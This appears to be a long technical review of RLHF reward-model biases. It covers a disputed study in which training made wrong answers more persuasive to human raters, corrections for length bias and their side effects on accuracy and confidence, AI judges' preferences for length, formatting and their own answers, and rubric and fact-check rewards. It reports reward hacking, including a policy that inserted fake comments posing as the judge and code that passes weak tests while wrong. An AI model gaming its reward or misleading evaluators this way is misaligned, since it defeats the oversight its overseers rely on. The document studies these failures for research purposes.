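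Leaving the passages out of the reward model's input is partly defensible, because real raters short of time can't check a long text either. A 5,000-token passage is perhaps 3,700 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at 240 words a minute, and the raters had three minutes. They were close to the raters with partial information that Lang and colleagues analysed. But a person with three minutes can still look up one quotation, which a reward model without the text can't do, and that small chance of detection would discourage a policy from inventing quotations.

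The source of the task-specific data weakens the comparison further. According to Chandna and colleagues, the people in the earlier study didn't see the full text either, but they had other help, such as opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The reward model had to imitate their verdicts without that help. The argument also doesn't apply to the general reward, because Chatbot Arena's users vote on replies to prompts they wrote themselves and so have at least read.

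The original paper contrasts its "standard, innocuous practices" with earlier studies that set out to produce misleading models. The re-examination argues that the set-up was so lopsided that the work belongs with those earlier studies. The original team replies that the work is a "model organism", a system that researchers build to display a particular failure, and that flawed rewards were part of the design. It adds that nobody prompted or fine-tuned the models to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded them for doing so.

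The team is right that a flawed reward isn't the same as an instruction to deceive. But the original paper claimed that "a standard RLHF pipeline" produces the failure, and a "model organism" can only show that the failure is possible. The paper would have been much less open to criticism if it had described the missing text.

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the human study on a repaired pipeline. Several experiments from 2026 test parts of the argument, mostly with automatic judges.

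In the closest study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. This run was a baseline for their own method. The judge saw the whole problem and the whole written solution. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. A policy can therefore learn to win approval for wrong answers even when the judge sees the full text.

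The tactics don't work as easily on people. The policy used authoritative language and declared problems flawed, but it also learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. A student checking a proof would presumably notice a line about the judge being convinced. The judge also went from writing 3,000 words per verdict to 500 over the course of training, whereas the human raters worked as hard as before.

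*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the comparison missing from the original study, for programming. Zhang trained small models on 250 coding tasks, rewarding one group for passing the usual three or so tests per task and another for passing about a hundred. The short test sets did reward wrong code. In the most thoroughly audited model, about half of the rewarded programs that failed the longer tests were definitely wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons or remained unclear. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the longer tests rose only from 14.5% to 15.2% during training, and the two groups ended within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that training selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

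This sounds like a contradiction of the programming result, but the two studies divide by different totals. Zhang asks how many accepted programs are wrong, and Wen and colleagues ask how many wrong programs get accepted. An invented example has both:

| Out of 100 programs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong, passes the easy tests | 20 | 25 |
| Wrong, fails the easy tests | 40 | 25 |
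| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 33% | 33% |
| Share of wrong programs that get accepted | 33% | 50% |

Training has removed programs that fail visibly, and the wrong programs that remain are the kind that pass the check. The false positive rate rises by 17 points although no program has become more deceptive. The same could happen with written arguments if training mostly removes those that contradict themselves. The reason for the rise matters little to someone who relies on the check, since a wrong program that passes is more dangerous than one that crashes, but it does matter for claims that a model has learned to mislead. Zhang also limits the finding to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 400 training steps, and no people judged the code.

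More recent evidence comes from *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which collected 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 people between explanations of whether a text was written by a person or an AI. When the text was AI-written and the two explanations disagreed, people preferred the correct one only 50.8% of the time, even though they could read the text. They also tended to prefer longer explanations. A reward model trained on such choices gets almost no information about which explanation is right. The model trained with that reward model wrote explanations that people preferred 62.2% of the time. This reproduces the first half of the pattern in the original study, where approval rose under a reward that barely depended on the truth, and does so with an ordinary preference dataset.

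A small legal experiment, with 84 test items and no human raters, is less informative. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training against an automatic measure of quality made a model's answers wordier, with more citations and jargon. An automatic score meant to detect this ended near its maximum of 1, and almost all the answers were wrong.

### What the original result still supports

The faults affected how the models were trained, not how people judged them. The raters, who had the full passages and could run the programs, accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. So the experiment still shows that reinforcement learning can make wrong answers more convincing to careful people with some access to the evidence, even when nobody asks for deception. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues suggests the same is true for people with no access to the evidence.

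The reading task was close to asking someone about a book they haven't read and having the answer graded by someone else who hasn't read it. This can happen in practice, since a chatbot may answer from sources it has only partly memorized, and a rater may not open them. But the 24-point rise doesn't show how RLHF affects a model that has the information it needs. When the one available rerun restored the text, the policy learned to answer correctly, apparently because that was the easier way to earn reward.

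The programming result holds up better, because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward did depend on running the code. It supports the narrower conclusion that a model trained to pass easy tests gets better at passing other easy tests, including ones students write, without getting better at solving the problem.

### A decisive test

None of these experiments tests the whole process in the theory, in which hurried raters' judgments train a reward model, the reward model trains a policy, and hurried raters then judge the policy's answers. Even in the original study, neither reward model for the reading task was trained on comparisons by people given three minutes and a passage. A decisive test would start by collecting comparisons from such people, on questions that the policy can answer from the text it receives.

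The researchers would then train five versions of one starting model. Four would use the new preference data, with the full passage given to the policy, the reward model, both, or neither. The re-examination restored the passage to both at once, so its results can't show which change mattered more. The fifth version would train on correctness, with some reward for clear argument to avoid the poor explanations the original control produced. All five should use the same prompts, present answer options in random order, and have no special checker for quotations. Each also needs several training runs, because a single run can drift into always answering "B".

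New raters, who don't know which version wrote each answer, would judge two sets of answers. The first would contain the answers the models give on their own, to measure accuracy, the false positive rate and the number of wrong answers accepted per hundred. In the second, the researchers would fix the opening of each reply so that every model defends the same wrong option on the same question. This removes the selection effect in the table of invented programs, because the versions can no longer differ in which mistakes they make. Some raters should have unlimited time, and the payment rule should reward raters for reporting their confidence honestly.

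The original study had about 100 wrong answers per comparison, enough to detect a rise of 24 points but too few to detect a modest one. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% probability takes about 390 independent judgments per model. The starting model and the five models trained from it would therefore need 2,340 judgments of the fixed wrong answers, or 117 hours at three minutes each. At the original rate of $3 or less per judgment, the raters would cost at most about $7,000. Judging the natural answers and allowing for differences between raters and training runs would raise that cost, but computing would probably remain the larger expense.

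If the version trained with full information on hurried raters' preferences writes more convincing wrong arguments than the version trained on correctness, the original paper's claim about preference training holds under fair conditions. If the difference appears only when the reward model lacks the passage, the problem is missing evidence, and developers can largely avoid it by giving reward models the relevant evidence. If both versions become equally persuasive, the cause is better writing in general, which no change to the raters would remove.

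## Removing one bias from the reward at a time

If raters give length too much credit, developers can correct for it in the preference data, in the reward model, during reinforcement learning or when they rank finished models. Each correction requires a judgment about how much credit length deserves and a check that nothing else got worse. Published work rarely includes that check.

### Correcting the data or the reward model

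Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, which helped on one dataset and failed on others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) review a later attempt by Bu and colleagues, in which balancing made the reward model 3.2 percentage points less accurate at predicting preferences. The policy trained with that reward model wrote answers averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. It won 25% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and lost 45%.

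Another approach separates length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, by Chen and colleagues, trains the model to produce two scores, one correlated with length and one not, then discards the length score. At any given answer length, policies trained on the remaining score did better than ordinary ones. But the discarded score can include legitimate credit for length. In Bu and colleagues' tests, both balancing and two-output separation more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

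Bu and colleagues therefore kept the length score and trained the reward model to learn from each prompt how much weight to give it. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers better than those from ordinary RLHF in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%. The answers were also shorter (228 tokens versus 261), though these results come from a single training run. Adjusting the weight to the prompt makes sense because a request for a packing list needs a much longer answer than a request for a capital city.

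Developers can also correct a finished reward model. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve of reward against length and subtract it from the score, while Fein and colleagues subtract a direction from the model's internal activations. Among other corrections, Bharadwaj and colleagues use rewritten examples to target jargon and vagueness, and PPO-M and PPO-C target stated confidence.

### Subtracting a length penalty

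The simplest correction charges the policy for every token during reinforcement learning:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ is the penalty per 100 tokens. An answer 100 tokens longer than another needs a score $\lambda$ points higher to receive the same reward after the penalty. The penalty is the same whether the extra tokens repeat an earlier point or warn the reader that boiling doesn't remove lead.

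### Adjusting the rankings

Developers who want a high ranking have a reason to train wordy models if the ranking rewards length. AlpacaEval, an automatic test, uses an AI judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a win rate that adjusts for length. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then sets that difference to zero. In outline, for model $m$, baseline $b$ and $N$ instructions,

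$$P(m \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(a_m + c_m(x) + k_m d\big), \qquad \text{adjusted win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sigma\big(a_m + c_m(x)\big)$$

where $a_m$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $c_m(x)$ allows for the particular instruction, $d$ is the scaled difference in length and $k_m$ is the effect of length on the judge. If $a_m$ and $c_m(x)$ are zero and $k_m$ is 0.5, a model whose answers are always one unit longer wins 62% of comparisons, but its adjusted win rate is 50%.

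The adjustment raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, so the AI judge's rankings are now closer to those of Arena's voters. But length also influences those voters, so the closer match doesn't prove that the bias is gone.

The regression also needs both long and short answers from every model, because otherwise it has to extrapolate how the judge would treat lengths that the model never produced. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of that range may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer can be too short to be useful, but the measure still depends on length.

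In 2024, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, adjusted Chatbot Arena's ranking for length and markdown formatting, and the order of the models changed. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time. *From Lists to Emojis* documents preferences for links and bold text as well. Adjusting for length does not correct for these other preferences, and adjusting for any of them can discount real quality along with appearance. Arena's *sentiment control* post acknowledges that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

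### What a length penalty did to accuracy and confidence

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether a length penalty has side effects. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection, with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model. They used GRPO for 600 steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.00003, and sampled four answers of at most 256 tokens for each prompt. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed. They set the penalty $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each value with four random seeds, for a total of twelve runs.

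They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The models answered the trivia questions in their own words and gave a probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
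| Free-form accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting levels, so the penalty, not RLHF alone, caused the damage. At $\lambda = 8$, free-form accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and stated confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked and did no harm.

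Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for this shift, in which training exploits confidence because it can no longer gain as much from length. The figures show a loss of accuracy more clearly than a move to confidence. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Higher confidence accounts for 4 points of the increase and lower accuracy for the other 15.

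Nobody knows why accuracy fell. The researchers expect that the penalty removed hedges, which reward models already score lower, but they didn't test whether the reward model gave the trained policies' answers higher scores when they sounded confident. They also didn't measure whether the penalised models declined to answer more often. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%, which suggests that results varied widely across the four seeds.

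The experiment also had little length bias to remove. Without a penalty, the average answer grew by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the 256-token limit left little room. The milder penalty brought answers back to about their starting length, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish reliably from chance. The clear harm came from the stronger penalty, which made answers 11% shorter than before training. That penalty was large. An answer that was 100 tokens longer needed 8 more points to offset it, while a sibling of this reward model separates good answers from bad ones by 10.7 points on average. The result is good evidence that a heavy length penalty can make a model less accurate, but weaker evidence that removing a length bias creates another bias.

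### How general the effect is

The experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A single AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded all the trivia answers. Larger models might lose less accuracy from the same penalty, or they might find other ways to earn the reward.

Sycophancy didn't change significantly. When a user asked "are you sure?", the models abandoned a correct answer 58%, 65% and 60% of the time as the penalty rose. Lamparth and colleagues had reason to think a length penalty might make a model more agreeable. Among 14,375 chatbot replies to Reddit posters whom other users had judged to be at fault, those that endorsed the poster's conduct were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the post. The experiment measured whether models give way when challenged, not whether they endorse someone's conduct, so it doesn't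 rule out an increase in endorsement.

Evidence from other training runs is mixed. Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models still got worse late in training, and the researchers noticed over-cautious refusals, though they didn't compare how often the unpenalised models refused. Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe also penalised over-long answers, and its scores for mathematics and exact instruction-following hardly changed. Its developers didn't report stated confidence or free-form factual accuracy, the two measures that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

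### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the matter

Developers often check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this test can't always show whether the correction removed a bias or just moved it, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof constructs an example, which is easier to follow if its three abstract features have names: length, confidence and correctness. The reward model adds them up with equal weight, although only correctness matters, and the correction removes length from the sum. Now imagine four developers who use the same reward model, the same correction and the same test answers. Every test score they compute is identical. They differ only in the language model they start from, and therefore in which features tend to occur together in the answers it writes.

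The covariance formula for RLHF gives the effect on each policy of removing the reward for length. Average confidence changes by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{confidence})/\beta$ and average correctness by $-\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{correctness})/\beta$. The table uses $\beta = 1$ and features with a standard deviation of 1, so covariances equal correlations.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Paper's verdict |
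|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the top row, the starting model's long answers are mostly padding, so the policy improves when the reward stops favoring length. In the bottom row, long answers are more often correct, perhaps because they contain the working, so the same correction makes the policy worse. The developer can't tell from the test answers which will happen, because those answers didn't come from the model they are about to train.

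Oddly, confidence falls in the row labelled "bias substitution". The paper counts any change in another irrelevant feature as substitution, even a reduction. The proof doesn't depend on confidence falling. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence rises, correctness still falls and all the test scores stay the same.

The formula also suggests a simpler explanation than pressure moving from one bias to another. The change in confidence it predicts depends on how length and confidence vary together in the starting model's answers, not on how much the reward model rewards confidence. If a model's longer answers contain more hedges, a length penalty removes hedges by making long answers rarer.

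The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on a fixed test correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and at 0.61 with those of PPO. Such a test is therefore informative but can't replace examining the policy. The proof also has an exception when the test answers come from the starting model. A developer can then reweight them to estimate what training will do, although the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

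### The evaluation that Lamparth and colleagues recommend

They advise developers to optimise one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, through either best-of-N selection or a short training run, and then compare the answers. The comparison should cover at least correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat it with at least two starting models from different families, since the table above shows how much the results can depend on the starting model.

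They should also report how the correction changed the spread of the reward model's scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL coefficient $\beta$. If the corrected reward produces a worse policy, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong, and if none does, length probably carried real information about quality.

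According to a second theorem, these comparisons are enough to distinguish success, substitution and overcorrection. This is close to true by definition, because the paper defines the outcomes by the changes that the comparisons measure. The practical difficulty is measuring correctness, because the theorem assumes that the developer knows the true reward of the policy's answers, which is rarely the case for open-ended questions. The comparisons also can't detect changes in features that nobody measured.

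### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues compared 30 published works with this standard and found that none reported enough evidence to certify a correction as successful. Five had at least one setting in which the corrected policy got worse. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the policy. None measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers.

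The 30 methods may still work, since the standard is new and demanding and researchers may not have collected the evidence it requires. Some of the five failures are also debatable. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the win rate for its summaries, as judged by GPT-4, fell from about 56% to 45% at one setting. Park and colleagues described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. Each setting had only one training run. Two of the other failures come from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-tests, including one of a method that Fein and Lamparth had developed.

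In the re-test, Huang and colleagues' curve-fitting method passed the usual check. Across answers to many different prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over five reward models. But training and best-of-N selection choose among answers to the same prompt, and there the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork Qwen 0.6B, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

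The practical effects were mostly small. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, the picks made after correction won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with those made before it. The largest loss was on school arithmetic, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### Letting quality set the direction of each update

A length penalty in the reward can make training favour a worse answer because it is shorter. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method designed to prevent this.

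Algorithms such as GRPO sample a group of answers to one prompt and compute each answer's advantage, which in the simplest version is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. A brevity bonus changes the group's average, so it can affect even answers that don't receive it. In the invented group below, the shortest answer gets a bonus of 0.12.

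| Answer | Tokens | Quality score | Advantage from quality | With bonus in the reward | Weng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.060 |
| B | 300 | 0.66 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.034 |
| C | 300 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.040 |
| D | 100 | 0.60 | −0.04 | +0.05 | −0.040 |

Because of the bonus, training encourages D most, even though D is one of the two worst answers. It also discourages B, the second-best answer, although B's reward hasn't changed.

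Weng and colleagues compute the advantage $A_i$ from quality alone and only then add a bonus:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i$$

The factor $h_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only for answers that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of such answers, so the bonus can never reverse the sign of an advantage. In the example, only B meets both conditions. The strength $\lambda_g$ is larger when the good answers in a group have similar quality scores, which makes brevity a tie-breaker, and smaller when one is clearly better.

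Sign reversals are common in practice. When Weng and colleagues used an earlier method to rescale the rewards of stored answers by length, 11.7% of advantages changed sign. When they first reduced the same quality scores to pass or fail, 0.3% did. This difference helps explain why length penalties designed for checkable tasks may work less well with graded scores.

The researchers trained Qwen3 4B with three random seeds and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash with one. For both models, the method used about 32% fewer tokens than training on quality alone. It kept 102% of the quality gain for Qwen and 98% for GLM, while two methods that put length into the reward kept 68% to 76% at similar lengths. When they retrained Qwen with the earlier method and cancelled every update whose sign had flipped, the share of the gain it kept rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. So the flipped signs caused part of the loss, but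 adjusting the strength of the bonus to each group also matters.

"Quality" here is an average over three benchmarks. For Qwen, more than 90% of the gain from training on quality alone came from creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged. Only one benchmark, a test of exact instruction-following, is scored by a program. Training on quality lowered Qwen's score on that test from 29.2 to 26.9, and the new method lowered it further to 26.0. GLM's score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with training on quality and to 39.0 with the new method. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges' preferences don't correlate with concrete measures of world knowledge, safety or instruction-following, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that answers are true.

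The token counts also include the reasoning that these models write before they answer, so some of the saving may come from text that users don't normally read. If so, the visible answers may look about as thorough as before.

The method leaves the reward model's mistakes in place by design. If the reward model scores the long answer about lead pipes above the group's average, training will still make that answer, including its false claim, more likely. The length bonus only favors shorter answers that also score well, and those may be just as wrong. None of the three benchmarks measures stated confidence or factual accuracy, so the results can't show whether the method avoids the harm that Lamparth and colleagues found. Someone could test this by training Llama 3.2 3B with each method until the answers are equally short, then giving both versions the same trivia questions. The comparison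 would be fairly easy because both teams used the same Skywork reward model.

Short answers can be nearly as accurate as long ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes models that answer questions about images and that learned to be brief from concise, correct training examples, without a length penalty. Its 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 30 tokens per answer, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5 4B, and was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 70.4%. Developers can check the answers to those questions, so the company could select training examples that were both short and correct. For advice about lead pipes, someone would first have to find out which short answers are true.

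## Changing who judges and what is judged

Adjusting a reward to offset a bias toward length or confidence still relies on the original judgment, in which someone read two answers for a few minutes and picked one. Developers can instead have the judge score specific criteria, give the job to another AI model, reward claims that pass a fact-check, or wait until the judge knows what happened to someone who followed the advice.

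### Scoring answers against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge uses to score an answer item by item. For the question about lead pipes, it might award two points for stating that boiling doesn't remove lead, award one for recommending a certified filter, and deduct two for a false claim about safety. The short answer would score 3 and the long one −1, regardless of how good its headings looked. This works because the person who wrote the rubric already knew that boiling doesn't remove lead.

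*JudgmentBench* tests rubrics on work where the right criteria are harder to write down. Its researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief, at three quality levels. They set the level by telling the model to be excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers then picked the better of two outputs for some tasks, and for others scored each output against a rubric that legal experts had written.

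| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in the intended order | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons recovered the intended order better and took less than half the time. The pooled correlation is much higher than the first row suggests because random disagreements cancel out when many lawyers judge the same task. It doesn't mean individual lawyers were nearly always right.

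But in 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the output that was meant to be better was also longer. The lawyers didn't simply pick the longer one, since that would have recovered almost the whole order. They also favoured the output meant to be better only slightly more when the difference in length was large, choosing it in 65.7% of comparisons in the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps and 64.0% in the quarter with the smallest.

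To find out how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 judgments on pairs they had seen before. The excellent output in each pair stayed the same. The weaker one had been shorter, and the model rewrote it to be longer than the excellent output by about the same margin. The table shows how often the lawyers chose the excellent output.

| Comparison | Judgments | When it was longer | When it was shorter |
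|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

A simple model splits the excellent output's advantage into a part that goes with length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving for the two parts gives 13.3 percentage points for $L$ and 7.0 for $Q$, so about 66% of the original advantage was associated with length. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 94%.

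The researchers rightly don't call this pure length bias. A longer legal document may be better because it deals with an exception that a shorter one leaves out. The model also wrote the new version of the weaker output from scratch, with room for more analysis, rather than padding the old text. The new version may therefore have been better, and the simple model counts any such improvement as an effect of length.

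The rubrics' poor result also has more than one possible explanation. When the researchers compared outputs from different quality levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The rubrics may have been too coarse to register real differences, or the outputs may have covered much the same ground, with the "excellent" ones just saying more about it. The intended quality order reflects what the researchers asked a model to produce, and nobody independently established which output would serve a client best. The follow-up also didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so it's unknown whether rubrics would have kept length from influencing the lawyers.

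When a rubric used as a training reward gives points for what an answer includes, a policy can earn them by including everything. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes reward hacking in this kind of training and adds a second objective that requires each unit of an answer to be necessary and factually correct. If four sentences of a 30-sentence answer satisfy the whole rubric and the other 26 add nothing, the answer gets full marks for coverage but scores poorly on the second objective. In the paper's experiments, the combined reward did better than other rubric-based methods. It uses the rubric to determine which units are necessary but relies on an AI grader to check whether they are correct.

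### AI judges

AI judges can read far more answers than a team of lawyers at much lower cost. *JudgmentBench* also tested eight AI judges, and all eight recovered the intended order better through comparisons than through rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended output in 89.0% of comparisons, well above the lawyers' 66.9%. It may have recognised quality better than the lawyers did or relied more on length. The researchers reversed the lengths only for the lawyers, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

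In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate padding from real completeness. For the padding test, a model expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, so an ideal judge would rate each original and its expansion as a tie. For the completeness test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, so an ideal judge would prefer the longer versions. The padding score in the table is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

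| Judge | Padding score | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

GPT-4o and Claude rewarded completeness but not padding. The other three judges also scored high on completeness, but a judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% on that test. Both tests are therefore needed to show that a judge is responding to content.

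The padding test is flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored the pairs by actual length, which is a fair way to measure a preference for length, but in those pairs the longer answer wasn't the padded one. The sample is also small, so Claude's score of −0.12 amounts to a margin of six pairs. Soumik also writes in one passage that all the judges preferred the shorter version, which contradicts these figures.

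Better instructions didn't reliably reduce the preference for padding. Soumik had the judges reason step by step, score five criteria and see each pair in both orders. Claude's agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its padding score also rose, from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o's rose from −0.04 to +0.28. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell. A developer who chose instructions by how well the judge agreed with people could therefore end up with a judge with a stronger preference for padding, which is perhaps unsurprising if those people prefer it too.

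Formatting had a larger effect than length. In 30 pairs that presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik and a volunteer chose it 57% of the time. Two people are a weak basis for comparison, especially since they agreed on only about half the pairs.

Soumik ran these tests in 2025, but newer judges also rate longer answers higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing which model had written them. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places better, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position in the list.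 In 200 simulated consultations, the difference was 1.66 to 3.00 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

Nobody in this study changed an answer's length while keeping its content fixed, so the longer answers may have deserved their ranks. A longer reply to a physician might include a dose adjustment that a shorter one leaves out. The physicians' blinded review is incomplete, so there is no medical standard to check the rankings against. Ansari and colleagues cite a more telling experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which long medical answers still got high scores when paired with unrelated questions. At least some AI judges evidently give credit for length even when it doesn't make an answer more useful.

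The study mainly tested whether judges favour their own answers. A model might rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. The bias changed little when the scoring criteria were removed (1.26 places, on a sample of 100 questions) or when the judges were told who had written each answer.

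If a developer trains a policy with a judge from the same model family, the judge may reward stylistic habits that the two models share. Using judges from several families would reduce that effect, but it wouldn't remove a preference for length that all the judges share, just as hiring more raters doesn't average out a shared mistake. An AI judge may also have no more information than a human rater about the claim it is judging. The judges that Hou and colleagues tested couldn't open the cited sources, and they mostly missed links that led to the wrong page. A judge that can't open sources has to rely on what it learned in training to decide whether boiling water removes lead.

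### Rewards for checked facts

An automatic fact-checker splits an answer into separate claims, looks for evidence on each and counts how many are supported. Training can then reward that count directly. In *FLAME*, an early example, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how ordinary preference training affected the factual accuracy of biographies written by Llama 2 70B. The model itself scored the answers for this training, so the preferences came from AI feedback rather than human raters.

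The table gives the average number of correct and wrong facts per biography. The last column shows how often an AI judge, comparing responses to general requests, preferred each model's response over that of the model with ordinary preference training.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Plus ordinary preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
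| Plus factual preferences only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Full FLAME method | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Ordinary preference training made the biographies longer, adding 3.5 correct facts and 8.2 wrong ones to each. The judge still strongly preferred the resulting model's answers. The same training did better on a separate set of 141 requests for information, where it added 6.9 correct facts and only 1.0 wrong one.

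To reward accuracy, Lin and colleagues sampled several answers from the model, measured the percentage of correct facts in each, and trained the model to prefer the most accurate answer to the least accurate. This alone reduced errors, but the model also gave fewer correct facts and became less helpful. The full method applied factual preferences only to requests that needed facts, kept the ordinary preferences, and changed the fine-tuning step so that the model learned factual answers from text it had generated itself. Compared with ordinary training, this produced biographies with slightly more correct facts and 6.5 fewer wrong ones, and the model was no less helpful. More than half the facts were still wrong, though this was a 2023 model answering from memory.

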